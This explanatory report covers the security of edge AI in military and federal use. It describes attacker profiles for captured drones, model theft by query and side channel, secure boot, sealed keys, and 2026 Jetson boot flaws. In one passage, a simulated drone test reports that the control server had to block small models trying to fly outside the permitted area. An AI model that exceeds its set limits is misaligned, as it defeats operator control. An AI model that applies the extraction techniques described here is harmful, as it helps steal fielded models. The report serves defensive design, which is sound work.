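# Security architecture for edge AI in contested and disconnected military and federal settings

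## What edge AI is and what it loses outside the data centre

Edge AI is artificial intelligence whose model runs on or near the device that gathers the data, instead of in a distant data centre. The device may be a drone, a vehicle, a camera on a tower, a laptop or a server small enough to travel in a truck. Armed forces and some civilian agencies use edge AI where networks are slow, hostile or missing. The device is also hard to protect there, because an enemy can jam its radio, feed it false signals or physically take it. A security architecture is the set of protections that must work under those conditions, covering everything from the chip and the start-up code to the people who approve, update and stop the machines.

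An edge device collects and analyses data in the same place. Most AI instead follows a cloud pattern, in which devices send their data to a large computing cluster, which analyses it and returns the results (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oak Ridge National Laboratory).

*Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that edge AI is possible because building a model and using it are separate jobs. Training takes huge datasets and a great deal of computing power, so it stays in the data centre. It produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Inference means running the trained model on new input, and a compressed, specialised model can do that on a small processor. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run the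 model, so copying one file amounts to stealing it. Walls and guards protect that file in a data centre, but at the edge every device in the fleet may carry a copy.

### Weak links, lost links and air gaps

The military describes bad or absent networks as DDIL (denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited) communications. The term covers a wide range of conditions, two of which need separate treatment here.

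A device on a weak link can still reach its servers some of the time. Ships are the standard example. In Breaking Defense's *Navy, Marines race for better at-sea connectivity using clouds* (2023), Rear Admiral Stephen Donald of the US 10th Fleet complained of not having constant cloud access at sea. Such a ship can still fetch a software fix or a list of revoked passwords, but later than it should.

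A disconnected device has lost a link it normally uses, perhaps for minutes or permanently. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to a human operator the shared weakness of today's unmanned systems, most of which crash or drift off course when it is cut. Some designers now plan for operation without a link. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reports on a Swedish startup whose attack drones pick targets with a small onboard model and no outside communications. Operators cannot send such a drone corrections after launch.

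An air-gapped system, by contrast, is kept off outside networks by design. It typically sits in a classified data centre, where isolation is itself a protection and where guards, administrators and mains power remain in place. Staff carry updates in by a controlled route. People confuse these systems with field devices because the same software can run on both. iHLS, a trade site for homeland security, describes portable servers from the contractor GDIT, built on Google technology, that are certified for classified work and keep running when disconnected. Outside a guarded building, such a server has the software of an air-gapped system but the physical exposure of a field radio. A vendor's assurance that a product "works air-gapped" therefore means that it runs without a network, not that it can withstand a hostile engineer with physical access to it.

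### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Protecting a field device depends heavily on a few cryptographic tools. Encryption scrambles data using a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits long, produced by a fixed calculation that works on files of any size. Changing a single weight in a model completely changes its hash, and with a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to build another file with the same hash.

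A digital signature ties a hash to whoever vouches for the file. The signer computes the signature from the hash with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to forge one.

Suppose an army sends a new target-recognition model to a vehicle. The release office hashes the weights file, signs the hash and encrypts the package. The vehicle decrypts the package, computes its own hash of the file and checks it against the signature using a public key it already holds. If someone has swapped the file, or a bad link has corrupted it, the check fails and the vehicle keeps its old model.

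Encryption, start-up checks and signatures don't fully protect a model. A conventional processor needs the weights in usable form to compute with them, and Oesch and colleagues point out that a model can be encrypted in storage, pass its checks at start-up and still leak its parameters while it runs. A valid signature proves only who released a file, so an official release that contains a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates) will still pass the signature check.

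In a data centre, a separate guarded machine can hold the encryption key and release it on request. A device that must restart without a network, such as a drone, has to carry the key or the means of rebuilding it, so anyone who steals the device takes that along with the encrypted data.

### Why agencies accept the risk

Agencies put models in such exposed places because connections to remote models often fail when they are needed most. CSIS reports that both sides in Ukraine have jammed communications and that Russian forces have jammed GPS across whole areas. Even a working link can be dangerous, because transmissions reveal positions. Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka showed how quickly an army can find and destroy a command post that reveals its position. A drone that classifies objects on board can send a few words, or nothing, instead of streaming its video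 to a remote model.

CSIS adds that local processing limits the exposure of sensitive data, because the raw data never crosses the internet. This benefit depends on the security of the rest of the system. In 2021 hackers gained access to 150,000 live cameras belonging to customers of the security company Verkada. Oesch and colleagues note that those cameras ran AI at the edge, and attribute the breach to a lack of basic protections such as strong passwords, encryption of customer data and proper network controls.

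Distance alone can be reason enough to move computing closer to troops. Special Operations Command Pacific, which runs US special forces in the region, works from Hawaii, and its parent command's second-largest data centre is 9,000 miles away, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI*. Light takes about a tenth of a second to travel there and back, before any processing. Bala Selvam, the command's chief technical officer, and Amazon's cloud division therefore drew up a plan for smaller computing nodes. Each would serve a few thousand troops, replacing larger nodes meant for divisions of 20,000 or more. The smaller nodes would need less power and infrastructure, and the planners hope they would be harder to target.

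According to Defense One, Joshua Hobgood of Amazon told the company's cloud summit in Washington that the plan originally assumed connectivity up to the point of conflict, with most inference in the cloud. The two men concluded only later that smaller models could do useful work in the field. The design is sensible for a weak link, but it is much less clear how well it would serve a unit that loses the link in the first hour of a war.

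The Marine Corps' Project Dynamis will evaluate software from Ditto that turns radios, phones and drones into a local network in which devices pass data directly to one another, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*. The project is part of a Pentagon effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Eric Hanft, a Ditto executive, argues that if two devices can communicate only through a server, they lose contact when the server is lost. In 2024, however, the project's then leader, Colonel Jason Quinter, called the cloud a critical requirement for the wider Pentagon effort.

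It is difficult to judge how hard the Marines have tested any of this. *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time*, published by the US military's own media service, DVIDS, describes work under denied or degraded communications with limited bandwidth, but Defense One found few details on whether anyone cut the cloud connection itself. A local mesh removes the dependence on a server, but it still produces the radio emissions that expose a unit.

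Civilian agencies use edge AI for more ordinary reasons. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs surveillance towers that detect people and vehicles along the border. The *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, counts 803 towers in the field and a plan for about 2,300 with autonomous functions by March 2034. (The assessment also gives the current number as 830, but only 803 fits the plan to add 1,497.) The autonomous type began as a pilot of four towers near San Diego in early 2018, according to San Marcos Corridor News' *Autonomous surveillance towers along the southwest border*.

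GDIT has developed a newer tower for sites off the electricity grid. FedScoop reports that it has solar panels, stands 80 or 120 feet high and detected objects up to eight miles away in tests. A GDIT executive told Defense One (2026) that the company uses a supplier of "edge autonomous solutions", whose models were trained to distinguish cows from people, and people with rifles from people without them. CBP wants autonomy mainly to reduce how many staff watch screens. That reason applies even where nobody is jamming communications, but an unattended tower in the desert still lacks the guards that protect a data centre.

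### How much model a small device can carry

The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that US military AI consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data, and that drone autonomy still needs significant involvement from pilots. Practice is somewhat behind what headlines about autonomous weapons suggest, partly because of hardware.

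Edge AI is limited by memory as well as by size, weight and power. A model with eight billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up four gigabytes before counting working memory. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes the power and computing available on drones of different sizes. A drone of a kilogram or more has a total power budget of at least 100 watts and can carry a desktop-class computer. A half-kilogram drone has about 50 watts and an embedded processor. The smallest class, about 10 centimetres across and weighing a few tens of grams, has a few watts in total, including for the motors, and a few megabytes of memory, roughly a thousandth of what the eight-billion-weight model would need.

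*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that more capable models need chips that are too heavy, expensive and power-hungry for small drones. GovAI expects armed forces to field sophisticated autonomy first on a few large, expensive aircraft, or through computers off the aircraft, which would again depend on a link that an enemy can jam. Cheap, mass-produced drones would have less sophisticated autonomy.

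GovAI estimates that most drones are at least one to three years away from carrying a model that matches today's best, if current hardware limits and the trend towards more efficient models continue. The forecast covers only whether a model can fit on a drone. A model that fits may still be too slow for fast flying or unreliable in untested conditions, and GovAI finds that today's large general-purpose models have both problems.

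Recent experiments show that small models running locally still perform far worse than models reached remotely. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested language models on simulated drone missions. Of seven models reached remotely through a routing service, three passed nine of ten missions. Of four models with up to eight billion parameters running on a laptop, two passed two of eight missions, one passed one, and one never replied. One of the two passes came on a mission in which the control server blocked the models' attempts to leave the permitted area, so that success was partly due to the server. The experimenters also shortened the long list of tool descriptions in each request to test whether it was overloading the small models, and found that the models' own errors were the main cause of failure.

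Narrower models look better, but their test results may not hold on a drone's hardware. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested small models that choose among set answers instead of writing text. The best scored 77.65% on a benchmark of drone mission decisions, but three of the four decision models never answered a question on the drone computer, for three unrelated reasons. In a separate comparison, a model file that did run on the drone computer was roughly 12 to 17 times slower than on a Mac, and some of its answers changed, though the file's hash would be the same on both machines. A matching hash shows that the approved weights arrived intact, but the approval is worth less if the testers ran the model on different hardware.

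Opponents also have access to the chips. GovAI reports that Nvidia's Jetson boards are the most widely fielded for this purpose and that China and Russia use them too. A CSIS (2026) study of Russian drones identified 705 AI-relevant components and found that US firms accounted for about 69% of the memory hardware and 57% of the processors. An opponent who builds with the same parts can practise attacking them long before capturing a device.

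The choice of model also affects what a thief could steal. Leading US companies keep their weights private and may refuse local deployment in combat zones, partly because they fear theft. GovAI says the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, come from China. A thief gains little from the public part of such a model, but the military's own fine-tuning, the mission data and the keys are still worth stealing.

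### What the building used to do

Much of a model's security in a data centre comes from the building and its staff. In the field, the device or the unit's procedures have to replace each of those protections.

| A data centre supplies | What goes wrong without it | Layer that must replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and locked rooms | An attacker can hold the device and open it | Encrypted storage, tamper detection, and deliberate erasure of keys (zeroization) |
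| Steady power | Sensors and alarms stop when the battery dies | Keys locked inside the chip, so that they stay safe with the power off |
| Constant monitoring | Nobody sees a change in the software for hours or days | Checks at start-up, local logs, and signed evidence of the device's state (attestation) at the next contact |
| Fast patching | Known flaws stay open | Signed updates that can arrive late or by hand, and a bar on reinstalling old versions |
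| Online identity checks | No server can confirm who is asking or withdraw a credential | Credentials that the device can check by itself and that soon expire |
| Staff who can stop a model | No one may be able to reach it | Limits set before the mission, and a stop control that works locally |

The replacement safeguards draw on the same battery, memory and processor as the model, and some interfere with the mission. A credential that expires after a day protects a lost radio but also locks out a patrol that is out of contact for two days. How much protection a device needs depends on who might attack it. Oesch and colleagues want designers to specify that attacker in advance, using a scale that runs from someone who can only put things in front of the camera to a laboratory that can take the chip apart.

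## What an attacker can do with a captured device

A captured drone may end up with a soldier who has a screwdriver or with a laboratory that can open chips, and a design that stops the soldier may do nothing against the laboratory. In November 2026, Oesch and colleagues proposed a threat model for edge AI, which describes the attackers a design has to withstand. They want designers to answer what an attacker can get from one device, what that makes possible against other devices, and how defenders can detect unauthorised changes and recover from them. The paper is a survey, and its categories come from reasoning about earlier attacks, not from new experiments.

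### Four attacker profiles

The model sorts attackers roughly by the access they need:

- A1 (inputs and queries): the attacker can choose what the device senses and observe the answers it gives by design. An enemy who parks a plywood tank in a field and watches whether a drone circles it has this much access.
- A2 (software control): the attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, but not the protected part of the processor.
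- A3 (device capture): the attacker holds the device. They can read its storage, connect to the debug ports that engineers use for testing, and measure its power use or radio emissions. They can also try simple fault injection, such as a brief drop in voltage that makes the chip skip a check.
- A4 (laboratory access): the attacker can also strip the packaging off a chip and place fine probes on its wiring.

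An attacker with a higher number does not always have the powers of a lower-numbered one. A soldier holding a drone has A3 access, but if the drone runs only signed software, the soldier still lacks the control over its programs that defines A2. An A2 attacker can also trigger some faults through software, without touching the device, so ruling out capture does not rule out every attack that sounds physical.

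Oesch and colleagues deliberately leave supply-chain compromise and the theft of release-signing keys off the scale. They treat each as a separate scenario, and their main capture case assumes an honest model owner. A drone that resists all four profiles could therefore still have a backdoor installed at the factory.

### Five goals that do not imply one another

Oesch and colleagues list five properties that defenders usually need. The first is secrecy of the model and its keys. The second is integrity, which means that nobody has altered the model, its settings or its updates. The third is correct execution, which means that the device carries out the whole calculation properly, from sensor input to final output. The fourth is robustness to deceptive inputs, which they group with protection of the training data. The fifth is containment and recovery across the fleet after an attacker has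 compromised a device.

Achieving one security goal, such as keeping a model's weights secret, does not guarantee another, such as robustness. Even if a drone's weights never leave a perfectly sealed chip, an enemy who paints the right pattern on a truck may still get the model to overlook the truck.

An intact model doesn't guarantee correct execution. An attacker with software control could leave the approved model file alone and alter the program that prepares each image, perhaps to crop out the edges of the frame. The file's hash would still match, but the model would miss any vehicle in the cropped area. Some designs achieve correct execution without secrecy. Oesch and colleagues describe a scheme that verifies the arithmetic of an untrusted accelerator (a chip that speeds up a model's calculations) but exposes the weights to it.

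An army that learns a drone has been captured can cut it off from the network and stop sending it updates, but it cannot recall model weights that the captor has already copied.

The list has no separate entry for availability, the device's ability to work when its users need it. Oesch and colleagues discuss this elsewhere, warning that quarantining a healthy drone can do as much harm as an attack. Availability deserves equal weight in military use, because a drone that erased its model at every hard landing would keep the model secret, but its crew would soon stop relying on it.

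### The attacker's budget

With enough resources, an attacker will probably extract something from a captured device. Oesch and colleagues therefore argue that a meaningful security claim has to state how many queries or physical measurements, how much time, what equipment and how many captured devices the attacker can use.

An attacker can train an imitation of a model from its answers to queries, without reading the weights. A remote service might limit each user to a thousand queries a day. An attacker who captures a drone and gets its model running on a workbench at 30 images a second can collect about 2.6 million answers a day, without the owner seeing any of the queries. At that rate, a defence that holds for ten thousand queries would last less than six minutes.

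Attackers can sometimes recover a model's weights by measuring a device's power use or radio emissions. These measurements are noisy, so attackers average many of them. Random noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so a countermeasure that makes the useful signal ten times fainter forces the attacker to take about a hundred times as many. That may be an obstacle on a battlefield, but it only delays an attacker who can leave the equipment running in a laboratory for a month.

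An attacker who captures ten drones can destroy several while learning how the chip is built, but one who captures a single drone has to avoid breaking it. Armies lose small drones in large numbers, so a security claim that holds only when the attacker has one unit has little value for them.

A usable claim might read, "An A3 attacker with three drones, ordinary bench equipment and ten million power measurements cannot recover the weights within 60 days." A buyer can test that claim and compare it with the fleet's expected losses, but can do neither with a claim of "military-grade protection". Comparing two products is harder because, as Oesch and colleagues find, research on edge AI lacks a consistent basis for comparing attacks and defences across hardware. Two suppliers could therefore quote the same number of measurements from tests of very different difficulty.

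### What captors have learned from real drones

The public record of captures contains many claims by governments with reasons to exaggerate or play down what happened. The best-known case is the RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy US spy drone that came down in Iran in late 2011. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) reports that Iran recovered the drone almost intact, and that US officials eventually confirmed its mission was to monitor Iranian military and nuclear facilities. Iran refused a US request to return it.

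How the drone came down remains disputed. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess*, an Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone and exploited a weakness in its navigation to make it land. The US government blamed a malfunction. The article also cites a Fox News report on a ten-week CIA investigation. In that report, a congressional official ruled out Iranian interference, although the CIA reportedly could not determine the cause.

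In April 2012, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that Iranian experts had deciphered the aircraft's codes and recovered some erased data. As proof, he cited entries from the drone's history, saying it had gone to California for technical work on 16 October 2010 and to Kandahar, Afghanistan, on 18 November, and had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound two weeks before the raid that killed him.

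Some analysts told the Monitor that such precise details suggested the onboard data had survived. An American source in Iran Times' *US says that's baloney* was more cautious, saying that the general had described only maintenance and flight records, which would not prove that Iran had cracked any US codes. The cautious reading is stronger, because a maintenance log might be stored unencrypted while sensitive files on the same device remain encrypted, and Iran could also have learned the dates in some other way.

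If the details did come from the drone, its protection against capture at least partly failed. The Monitor reports that the aircraft was believed to erase its data after a malfunction, and Fox's account suggested that a faulty data stream might have prevented this. If so, the same failure that brought the drone down could also have disabled this safeguard.

Iran learned the captured aircraft's shape. Israel shot down an Iranian drone in February 2018, and The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy* reports that experts who studied the footage and wreckage agreed it strongly resembled Iran's Saeqeh, a design based on the captured aircraft. The resemblance is little evidence of what Iran learned about the software. Janes' *Iran unveils new version of armed stealth UAV* reports that Iran once displayed an armed version with no apparent targeting system and with four missiles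 fixed under the body, which would make it much easier to see on radar.

The owner of a captured device may never find out how much the captor has learned from it. Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, said soon after the loss that it was difficult to know how much Iran would get from the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Return to Sender*. The owner therefore has to plan for a bad case without evidence that it has happened.

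The recent captures in Ukraine include AI-guided drones. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times on Russian Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia. Some failed to explode and stayed intact. Reporters photographed a small computer inside two of these, and Nvidia identified it from the pictures as its Jetson Orin.

Ukrainian officials said that the module from a strike on 6 July was not encrypted, and that they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and examine code showing which targets its makers had trained it to recognise, such as propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same report, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed three people that day. Nvidia's identification of the computer is therefore firmer evidence than the officials' account of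 its contents. If their account is right, the captor needed only to read the storage, which is the simplest part of A3 access, and any model weights on the module would be readable too.

A captured drone can also expose its makers' suppliers. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the V2U, another Russian drone with a Jetson Orin, and in June 2025 named one Russian and two Chinese companies as key suppliers of its components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that investigators also found a modem, fitted with a Ukrainian phone company's SIM card, that an operator could use to take control of the drone. The phone company could then look for similar cards and block them.

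By contrast, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us found no communication components of the kind needed for operator control. The two accounts may describe different versions of the drone. A captor who generalises from one drone can easily be wrong about the rest of the fleet.

Russian forces captured and took apart a Hornet, a US-made AI strike drone that Ukraine uses against supply roads. Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reports that they reverse-engineered the hardware but didn't get the software that makes it work. The article relies on another Ukrainian outlet and doesn't explain how either outlet could know what Russian engineers had read from the chips. It is therefore stronger evidence that the airframe was lost than that the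 model is safe.

### A reconnaissance drone lands intact

Suppose an army's reconnaissance drone loses its link and lands undamaged in a field behind enemy lines. Its onboard model, which the army has fine-tuned on its own imagery, picks out military vehicles. The drone encrypts its storage but has no other protection against capture. The army changes its radio keys every day and its model about every two months. The lifetimes below are rough assumptions for this example.

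| What the drone holds | What the captor can do with it | How fast its worth decays |
|---|---|---|
| Radio network keys | Listen to other units and send them false messages | Within a day for live traffic, once every unit has changed keys |
| The drone's own identity key | Pose as the drone when contacting servers or other units | When the credential expires, or when every unit has stopped accepting it |
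| Storage key | Decrypt the model, logs and maps | Not at all for files the captor has copied |
| Weights | Run the model, find what it misses and design disguises | Over weeks or months, as the army retrains it |
| Logs | Learn launch sites, flight times, past faults and what the drone saw | Within hours for a crew that moves, over months for habits and fixed bases |
| Maps and terrain images | Infer planned routes and areas of interest | Within days for one mission, over months for permanent sites |
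| Radio protocols and firmware (the device's built-in software) | Recognise the drone's signals and look for flaws that other drones share | Over months or years, until the army updates the fleet |
| Airframe and sensors | Copy the design and trace its suppliers | Over years |

The value of most of these items to the captor depends on how long they stay in use after they are extracted. If a secret stays in use for *L* days after the landing and the captor needs *T* days to extract it, the captor has *L* − *T* days to use it against the army, or none if *T* is larger. A laboratory that takes three days to recover the daily radio key cannot use it to send false messages, because the key has already changed. If the same laboratory takes 20 days to recover model weights that stay in service for 60 days after the landing, it has 40 days to test camouflage against the exact model the army's aircraft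 are still using.

The formula covers only future use. The captor may have recorded encrypted radio traffic before the drone landed, and an old key may decrypt those recordings long after the army has replaced it. Some protocols prevent this by creating a temporary key for each session and deleting it afterwards, which works only if the key is actually deleted.

The army also has to notice the loss. A drone that goes silent may have crashed, been jammed or landed in front of an enemy patrol, and its operators cannot tell which. The safest policy is to start replacing shared keys at the first unexplained silence, but that becomes burdensome for a force that loses drones every day. A unit that is out of contact also won't hear about the change, so for that unit *L* lasts until someone reaches it.

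Captured weights lose value partly because the battlefield changes. Models that recognise targets need continuous updates from real-world data as opponents improve their evasion, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A model stolen this month may be a poor guide to the one in use next season. But it can stay useful for longer than the update schedule suggests, because a disguise that fools one model often fools related ones, including its successor and the models on sister drones.

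The onboard software can also reveal how an army fights. Thakur, a retired Indian Air Force pilot who writes on military technology, observes that a long-range autonomous drone stores on its chips the tactics that a pilot would keep in memory. A captor who reads the route-planning code could learn how the drone evades air defences. Retraining the vehicle-recognition model would not change that code, so the army would also have to change its tactics.

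The hardware stays valuable to the captor longest. A small team in the US military's research office planned an attack drone, LUCAS, by taking apart an Iranian-designed Shahed recovered from Ukraine, according to To Vima's *America's Best New Weapon in Iran Is a Drone Inspired by Iran*. Encryption does not prevent that kind of copying. The army in this example can do more to protect its data, which depends most on the storage key. The captor can copy the encrypted files on the first day and work on the key for years, and the army cannot later stop that key from opening the copies.

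## Secure start-up, stored keys and tamper response

An unattended device has to produce its storage key by itself every time it starts, and a program that takes control early enough may be able to get the key too. Protecting stored weights therefore begins with controlling what the processor runs at power-on.

### From the first code to the model

In secure boot, each start-up program runs the next one only if it has a valid signature. Nothing can check the program that runs first. Engineers call that program, and the hardware it depends on, the root of trust.

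Nvidia's Jetson, the small computer found in the Russian drones, is a useful example because its documentation is public. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, with some detail from Nvidia's *Security Keys List*, start-up goes roughly like this:

1. The processor runs the BootROM, a program built permanently into the chip.
2. The BootROM reads a hash of the owner's public key from fuses, which are microscopic one-way switches. It hashes the public key supplied with the bootloader (the program that loads the rest). If the two hashes match, it uses that key to check the bootloader's signature.
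3. The bootloader's stages check and load one another. The last is UEFI, the firmware that starts the operating system.
4. UEFI consults its own list of approved signers and checks the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, along with a small set of start-up scripts.
5. The scripts unlock the encrypted disk, and an application loads the model.

A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so an attacker cannot clear the stored hash and write another key's hash. An attacker might still try to turn more zeros into ones, so the device maker burns a fuse called SecurityMode, which blocks most further writing.

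None of this protects a Jetson by default. The company that builds it into a drone has to create the keys, burn the fuses and sign the software. It also has to replace the development keys that come with Nvidia's software, including the ones for signing firmware updates. If it doesn't replace them, the device will still check signatures, but anyone with the same development software may be able to produce valid ones.

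The chain also doesn't cover the model. Nvidia lists keys for signing the kernel and its add-on modules but none for neural network files. Jetson's disk encryption doesn't verify the model either, because it uses AES-XTS, which conceals data but doesn't detect changes to it, so the application that loads the weights has to check their signature.

### Old software with a valid signature

A bootloader with a serious flaw still has a valid signature after a newer version replaces it, so an attacker can reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Nvidia gives this as the reason for adding a version counter that can only go up.

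Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* sets out the rule. Let *S* be the version number in the software and *H* the number in the hardware.

- If *S* = *H*, the device loads the software.
- If *S* > *H*, it loads the software and burns more fuses until *H* equals *S*.
- If *S* < *H*, start-up stops.

The Jetson Orin has 128 fuse bits for its anti-rollback counter, so raising the counter every month would use them up in ten years and eight months. The chip doesn't have enough fuses to give every component its own counter. Instead, the fused counter protects one small signed configuration file that lists the lowest acceptable version of everything else. In Nvidia's demonstration, the file sets version 3 as the minimum for UEFI, and the device does not start with version 1 installed.

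That refusal could also leave the owner's drone unable to start if a crew reinstalls last month's software because the new release keeps crashing. Orin can hold two copies of the configuration file. Whether the counter moves depends on the lower of their version numbers, so a fallback copy stays usable for a while.

The fused counter advances only if the maker has burned a separate opt-in fuse. A data sheet can accurately list "rollback protection" either way, so a buyer needs evidence that the maker burned the fuse on the units it delivered.

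### Secure boot and measured boot

Measured boot keeps a record instead of enforcing a rule. Each stage hashes the next one and adds the hash to a protected register before running it. If *R* is the register and *c* the next component, the update is

*R*(new) = hash( *R*(old), hash(*c*) )

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The only practical way to reach the expected final value is to load the same components in the same order. Nvidia's *Device-Side Operations* describes an Nvidia tool that computes the expected value from the release files.

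If an attacker reinstalls last year's flawed bootloader on a drone whose maker never burned the opt-in fuse, secure boot will run it because its signature is valid. Measured boot won't stop it either, but the register will hold a different value, and anyone who compares that with this year's expected value will see that something has changed.

If an attacker writes a new bootloader but has no key to sign it with, secure boot refuses to run it. Measured boot alone would run the malicious bootloader and correctly record its hash. That record helps only if somebody reads it or if something the attacker wants depends on it. A disconnected drone may have nobody to report to, so the useful option is to make the storage key depend on the register that holds the hash.

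Neither signature checks nor measurements detect an attacker who exploits a flaw in the current approved software. The signature is valid and the measurement matches the expected value because the code is exactly what the owner released.

### TPM, DICE and sealed keys

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small protected component that holds keys and the measurement registers. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that publishes the standard, describes the TPM as a hardware-based root of trust, though many TPMs are now software running in a protected part of the main processor.

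The choice between a separate TPM chip and a firmware TPM matters if someone captures the device. A separate chip stores its secrets outside the main processor, but an attacker with A3 access can sometimes intercept data on the wires that connect the two. A firmware TPM has no such wires, but it is only as trustworthy as the start-up chain that loaded it. Jetson offers a firmware TPM. Nvidia's *Firmware TPM* describes a scheme in which the manufacturer generates a random 256-bit secret for each device, burns it into fuses and then discards its own copy. The device derives its TPM's identity from that secret.

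Software upgrades can change this identity. The 2026 edition of Nvidia's *Firmware TPM* warns that a newer release generates one type of identity key differently from an older release. An owner who upgrades has to keep the old TPM software, move to another key type or issue new certificates. This is easier to do for vehicles in a depot than for those already in the field.

Very small devices may have no room for a TPM. DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine, needs much less hardware. The chip holds one secret that only the first start-up code can read, and it locks the secret away before anything else runs. Each stage then derives a new secret for the next:

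secret(*n* + 1) = derive( secret(*n*), hash(code(*n* + 1)) )

If an attacker changes any start-up stage, every later secret changes, and the device can no longer prove its old identity or decrypt data stored under the old keys. A legitimate update also changes these secrets, so the design needs a way to preserve the device's identity and its access to stored data.

Sealing applies the same idea to a stored key. The device encrypts its weights, and the TPM releases the decryption key only if the measurement registers hold approved values. On the drone with last year's bootloader, the register values would not match, so the weights would stay encrypted, even without a network connection.

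Vendors also use words like "sealed" and "locked" for weaker arrangements. Jetson's standard disk encryption ties the key to the device but not to the software. Nvidia's *Disk Encryption Concepts* explains that a protected service combines a stored key with the chip's serial number and then the disk's to produce the passphrase, using no measurement of the running software. To protect the passphrase, the service should answer once during start-up and then refuse further requests until the next restart. Canonical's *Full disk encryption with OP-TEE*, for Ubuntu on Arm processors, also has a protected program decrypt a "sealed" key and then lock itself until the next boot. A buyer should ask whether a sealed key depends on the chip, the software state or both.

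True sealing also complicates updates. Each update changes the measurements, so the release office must approve the new values before the device restarts. If the office makes a mistake, the army loses access to the model.

### What researchers found in Jetson in 2026

Jetson's reliance on timing failed twice in 2026. On 31 March the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-24154* (2026), a start-up flaw that anyone with physical access could exploit. A related flaw, listed in stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson Linux initrd nvluks TApp Not Disabled Info Disclosure*, left the disk-key service running when it should have shut down. ABNewswire's *Th3_H1tchH1ker Breaks NVIDIA Jetson Orin Secure Boot* (2026), a press release from the finder's training company, reports that the two flaws together let an attacker take control during start-up and watch the disk being unlocked. Nvidia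 fixed both in versions 35.6.4, 36.5 and 38.4 of its software.

Those three versions then appeared on a new list of vulnerable versions. Kaiser's *Security Advisory* describes another attack route, which the security firm ONEKEY found in May 2026, through one of Nvidia's own start-up scripts. Someone with physical access could take control early in start-up and recover the key to the encrypted disk. The attack worked on a device whose disk was already encrypted, and secure boot did not stop it because the script was genuine Nvidia code that secure boot was supposed to allow.

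Kaiser still considers Nvidia's overall design sound, which seems fair because nobody broke the encryption or forged a signature. But the design gives the disk key to whatever controls the machine at one point early in start-up, and an ordinary scripting mistake let an attacker take control at that point. Sealing might have blocked the attack, but only if the measurements covered the settings and files the attacker altered.

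ONEKEY reported the flaw on 20 May and published it on 3 September. By then Nvidia had fixed three branches of its software but not the 38 series, which serves the newer Thor modules. The fix cannot protect a drone that an enemy already holds. Owners who could not update could put a password on the firmware menu, and Kaiser advises anyone facing advanced attackers to replace a default fused key with their own.

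Setting up every device in a fleet identically creates another risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) records an insecure Jetson default that could expose encrypted data across devices sharing the same machine ID, a number that should be different on each device. A factory that copies one finished disk onto 500 drones could easily give them all the same ID.

Commercial risk scores are a poor guide here. Stack.watch lists a 0.01% chance that anyone will exploit the key-service flaw within 30 days, but that score covers attacks in general and was not designed to predict what a state laboratory would do with a captured drone.

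### The device that has to unlock itself

When a drone's computer restarts in flight after a power dip, nobody is there to type a password. The computer must unlock its own disk within seconds, or the drone loses access to its model. If the drone later lands in enemy territory, a captor can press the power button and the computer will unlock the disk again.

Sealing doesn't protect the model on a drone that is captured whole. The drone's software is unmodified, so the measurements are correct and the TPM releases the key. Nvidia says its disk encryption is meant to protect data even when someone removes the disk, but an enemy who has the whole drone has no reason to remove it. The captor can query the model immediately. Obtaining the weights still requires extracting them from the running device's memory, and isolation during inference can make that harder.

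The alternative is to keep part of the key somewhere else.

| Source of the key | After an unplanned restart | If an enemy takes the device | Cost to the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device alone | It unlocks by itself | It unlocks for the captor too | None until capture |
| Operator's token or PIN | It waits for the operator | It stays locked if it was off and the token is elsewhere | Unusable in flight, and people lose tokens and forget PINs |
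| A nearby vehicle or ground station | It requests the key by radio | It stays locked once the others refuse | Needs a working link and reveals a position |
| Powered memory only | The key is gone | The key disappears if power fails or an alarm erases it | One power fault removes the model until someone reloads the key |

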